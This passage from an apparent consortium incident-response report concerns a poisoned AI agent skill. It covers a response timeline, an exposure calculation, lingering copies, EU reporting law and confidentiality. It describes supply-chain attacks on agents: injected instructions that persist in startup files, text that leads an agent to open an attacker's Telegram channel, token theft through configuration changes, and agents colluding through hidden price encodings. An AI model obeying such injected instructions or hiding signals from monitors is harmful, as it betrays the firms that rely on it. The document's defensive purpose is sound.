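| Hour 36 | Alert | A buyer at the pump maker questions an order for an unfamiliar seal. The firm suspends the skill, saves its logs and sends the secretariat the package's hash. |
| Hours 37–38 | Notice | The duty officer reproduces the false part number in a sandbox and warns all members. |
| Hours 38–40 | Block | The secretariat withdraws its approval. Each firm stops the skill and confirms that its agents refuse the package. |
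| Hours 40–48 | Revoke keys | The three exposed firms cancel their stolen tokens and issue new ones from clean machines. The secretariat stops accepting the publisher's signatures. |
| Hours 48–72 | Find copies and memories | Firms search their machines for the package and check everything their agents saved since hour 0. |
| Days 4–6 | Roll back | Members restore clean memories, correct the knowledge base and contact suppliers about wrong orders. |
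| From day 8 | Readmit | A repaired version goes through the full admission procedure, and two firms try it before the others. |

The three exposed firms should cancel stolen tokens as soon as they learn of the theft, even before hour 40. They should issue new ones only after removing the skill or moving to a clean machine, because otherwise the skill could steal those too. All members need to block the skill before restoring their agents' memories, or it may write the same notes again. They should also copy logs and memories before deleting anything, since the clean-up can destroy evidence.

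Revocation works only if agents check for it. Reid and colleagues give the example of a buyer who authorises a purchasing agent to spend $20,000 and later corrects the limit to $10,000. The agent checks its limit only at the start of a negotiation that lasts several days, so it closes a deal above the new limit. Immediately before every commitment, the pump maker's host should check that the agent's credentials and spending limit are still valid.

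Finding the affected knowledge-base entries is manageable. At 500 new entries a month, members would have added about 27 during the 40 hours the skill was active. The secretariat can quarantine all of them and, at five minutes each, check them in a little over two hours. It must then check any entries derived from the false ones.

Members can't roll back an order in the same way. Reid and colleagues suggest a clearance period, during which either party can intervene before a transaction becomes final. With a 24-hour period, the pump maker could cancel any wrong order placed since hour 12, but would have to negotiate with the supplier about earlier ones. But urgent orders would also wait a day unless a person approved them.

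### Firm-hours of exposure

One way to measure the value of notice is to add up the hours during which each firm runs the poisoned tool:

exposure = number of firms × (hours until discovery + further hours until removal).

All figures in the table are illustrative.

| Response by the 25 firms | Calculation | Exposure in firm-hours |
|---|---|---|
| Shared notice, with removal 4 hours after discovery | 25 × (36 + 4) | 1,000 |
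| Separate discovery, which takes another 48 hours on average | 25 × (36 + 48) | 2,100 |
| Shared notice, with removal in 2 hours instead of 4 | 25 × (36 + 2) | 950 |
| Shared notice, with discovery after 18 hours instead of 36 | 25 × (18 + 4) | 550 |

Shared notice roughly halves the total, to 1,000 firm-hours, and 900 of those come before anyone notices the tool. Once members can remove a tool within four hours, they gain much more from better detection than from an even faster response.

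One slow firm can undo some of the benefit. If 24 firms remove the tool in four hours and the last takes a week, the total rises from 1,000 to 1,164 firm-hours. That firm can also keep writing false entries to the knowledge base, so the secretariat should block its write access until it confirms removal.

The measure suits harm that builds gradually, such as overpaying for seals. It is less useful for stolen tokens, because an attacker may need only a few minutes to take everything. Rapid notice still helps, because firms can cancel the tokens before the attacker uses them.

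### Delisted components that keep running

Removing a tool from a registry stops new installations from that registry but leaves existing copies in place. Li and colleagues point out that the skill format provides no way to send a revocation to those copies.

After the quick takedown of the skills.sh campaign, Zenity Labs warned that copied instructions might remain in other repositories, on sites that aggregate skills and on users' machines. Li and colleagues cite Zenity's report but state that copies did remain. They also treat the seven copies of the malicious setup guide as separate locations, so that removing one left the others reachable. According to Zenity, all seven were in the same repository, so deleting it removed them all. The better reason to expect surviving copies is that neither company could delete what users had already installed.

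Attackers can also publish a similar component under a new name. Snyk's *Inside the 'clawdhub' Malicious Campaign* reports that ClawHub removed a malicious skill on 3 February, but a variant with a slightly different name was active and had nearly 100 installations. TechRadar reports that Zenity found hundreds of empty package names that someone appeared to be reserving for later attacks. The consortium's notice should therefore list the publisher's identity and any outside addresses the component contacts, as well as the component's name and hash.

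Zenity advises firms to treat an agent and its machine as compromised if a malicious skill's code ran. If the skill was only installed, it advises them to investigate, and to replace any credentials the code could have reached unless they can rule out that it ran. Network logs are especially useful because the program in this campaign deleted itself after running. The attacker switched one part of the campaign to a new address on 30 July, so a firm that searched only for the old address could have missed some infections.

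Deleting the skill may also leave its changes behind. A skill can add instructions to the files an agent reads at startup, and the agent will follow them after the skill is gone. Li and colleagues recommend software that detects unauthorised changes to memory and configuration files, or settings that make those files read-only during normal work. Researchers at Check Point found that a changed configuration setting in Claude Code could send all its traffic, including login tokens, to an attacker's server. Later versions fixed the flaw.

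An attacker may also open a new channel to the agent. Reid and colleagues cite a demonstration by Zenity in which injected text made an OpenClaw agent set up a Telegram connection and take messages from the attacker through it. Firms therefore need to compare an agent's current connections with the approved list before returning it to work.

For future incidents, the consortium could issue approvals that last 24 hours. The host software would renew them automatically and stop any component whose approval had expired. This would eventually disable forgotten copies that run under approved host software, including those on laptops that missed the notice, but not copies that employees had moved to another agent. If the secretariat's systems failed for a day, all 25 firms would lose their tools, so members might prefer a longer period for tools that cannot spend money or read confidential data.

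### What members should agree beforehand

Reid and colleagues recommend that members of a federation make incident reporting mandatory, agree on a response plan and jointly test the combined system. The table lists rules for the consortium based on these recommendations, with suggested time limits.

| Subject | Rule |
|---|---|
| Notice deadlines | A member reports a credible suspicion within one hour. The secretariat warns everyone within another hour, and members block the component within two more. |
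| Access to evidence | Members keep full logs for a year. They give relevant extracts to an independent examiner within a day. |
| Power to suspend | The duty officer can suspend a component or disconnect a member's agent for 72 hours. Three members must approve any extension. |
| Warnings about the secretariat | Any three members can issue a notice through a channel that the secretariat does not run. |
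| Liability | The agreement names who pays for wrong orders, clean-up work and mistaken suspensions, up to a fixed limit. |
| Joint exercises | Twice a year, the secretariat plants a harmless test component and times how long each firm takes to report and block it. |

Liability is likely to cause the most argument. If the pump maker's agent orders €3,600 worth of the wrong seals, the loss could fall on the pump maker, the skill's publisher, the secretariat that approved the skill, or the supplier if it accepts a return. The consortium could share losses that occur before the notice and make any firm that misses the blocking deadline pay for losses after that. This would give every firm a reason to act quickly. Members should also protect anyone who reports in good faith, or a firm's lawyers may advise it to wait for proof before reporting.

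An exercise also tests the assumptions in the firm-hours calculation. If the slowest member takes 30 hours to block a harmless component, the consortium cannot expect removal in four hours during a real attack.

### Legal duties to report

Since 11 September 2026, the European Union's Cyber Resilience Act has required manufacturers to report flaws that attackers are exploiting and severe security incidents in software and connected devices. According to Jones Day's *EU Cyber Resilience Act 24-Hour Reporting Duties Start September 11, 2026* (2026), the duty covers products already on the market, although most of the Act's other requirements don't apply until December 2027.

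The European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act* page summarises the deadlines for reporting exploited flaws and severe incidents. A manufacturer must send an early warning within 24 hours of becoming aware of either and a fuller notification within 72 hours. The final report is due 14 days after a fix becomes available for an exploited flaw, and within a month for a severe incident. Reports go through one platform to a national incident-response team and normally also to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency.

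A poisoned update could easily qualify as severe, because the Act's definition includes incidents that can lead to malicious code running on a user's systems. The recitals reproduced with the European Union's *Article 14 Reporting obligations of manufacturers* (2024) give the example of an attacker inserting malicious code into the channel a manufacturer uses to release security updates.

It is less clear which agent components the Act covers. The European Union adopted it in 2024, before the skill format existed. The table's application of the Act's definitions to the consortium is an interpretation, not settled law.

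| Item | Likely position under the Act |
|---|---|
| Skill with scripts or local tool server, supplied commercially | Covered, so the publisher must report |
| Skill that contains only written instructions | Uncertain, because the Act defines software as computer code |
| Free open-source component that its maker does not monetise | Outside the manufacturer's duties, although an organisation that supports its development may have lighter ones |
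| Remote tool server that forms an essential part of a covered product | Covered, if the product's manufacturer designed it or is responsible for it |
| Remote tool server sold as an independent cloud service | Generally outside this Act; a separate EU directive deals with cloud services |
| Registry that only hosts components | Hosting alone does not bring the operator under the Act |
| Knowledge-base entry or agent card | Probably outside, because it contains data instead of code |

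The secretariat might have to report incidents itself if it builds and signs packages for small publishers, because a distributor that places a product on the market under its own name counts as the product's manufacturer. The Commission published guidance on remote services and open-source software in July 2026, according to the independent guide cyberresilienceact.eu. The guidance isn't binding, but it is a sensible place for the consortium's lawyers to start.

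The Cyber Resilience Act places the duty to report mainly on manufacturers, although NCSC Ireland's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* says that "all entities" must now report. The pump maker doesn't take on this duty merely by using a poisoned skill. It can report voluntarily, and the authorities must keep the information confidential. Other laws may still apply, for instance if personal data has leaked.

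The consortium can't rely on the Act for rapid warnings. Manufacturers must warn the authorities within 24 hours. They must also inform affected users, but the Act sets no fixed number of hours for this. If members first heard of the tool 24 hours after its discovery and removed it immediately, their exposure would be 1,500 firm-hours instead of 1,000. Small companies also face no fine for missing the 24-hour deadline, so the consortium should put its own deadline in its contracts with publishers.

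### Confidentiality, competition and false accusations

Members may object that joint investigations would expose their trade secrets. Ko and colleagues warn that contracts, regulations or privacy rules may forbid companies from sharing full logs. Members can usually start by sharing less sensitive information, such as component hashes and timestamps, and let an independent examiner see the rest.

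A summary of agents' messages can lose important evidence. Ko and colleagues describe two agents that collude through the way they write prices, with 12.450 carrying a different secret signal from 12.45. A log that stores both as the same number would erase the signal. Each member should therefore keep the original messages, even if it initially shares only a summary.

Competition law raises a different problem, because many of the 25 firms compete with one another. Joint monitoring might give them a reason to exchange prices, order volumes or customers' names, which could help them coordinate. But somebody has to look at prices to detect collusion between agents. Reid and colleagues describe a marketplace that monitors sellers' prices and suspends agents that appear to collude. The consortium could have an outside examiner with no stake in the parts trade monitor prices and report only suspicious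 patterns. The consortium's lawyers should approve the list of shared fields before monitoring starts.

Firms may also fear false accusations. A distributor could report a rival's tool to take it out of service, or an attacker could use a stolen identity to trigger a suspension. Even honest reports will often be wrong if members act early. If a one-day suspension costs each firm €200 in extra work, and a real attack would cost each firm €3,600 over the same day, suspension is worthwhile whenever the chance of a real attack exceeds about 5.6%. At that threshold, 17 out of 18 suspensions would be unnecessary.

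A suspension notice should identify the package and the observed behaviour without accusing its publisher of wrongdoing. Every report needs a signature and enough detail for others to repeat the test, and the publisher should have a chance to respond within a day. If neither the secretariat nor another member can confirm the behaviour within 72 hours, the suspension ends for the consortium. The firm that reported it can keep the package switched off for its own agents, since some attacks are hard to reproduce.
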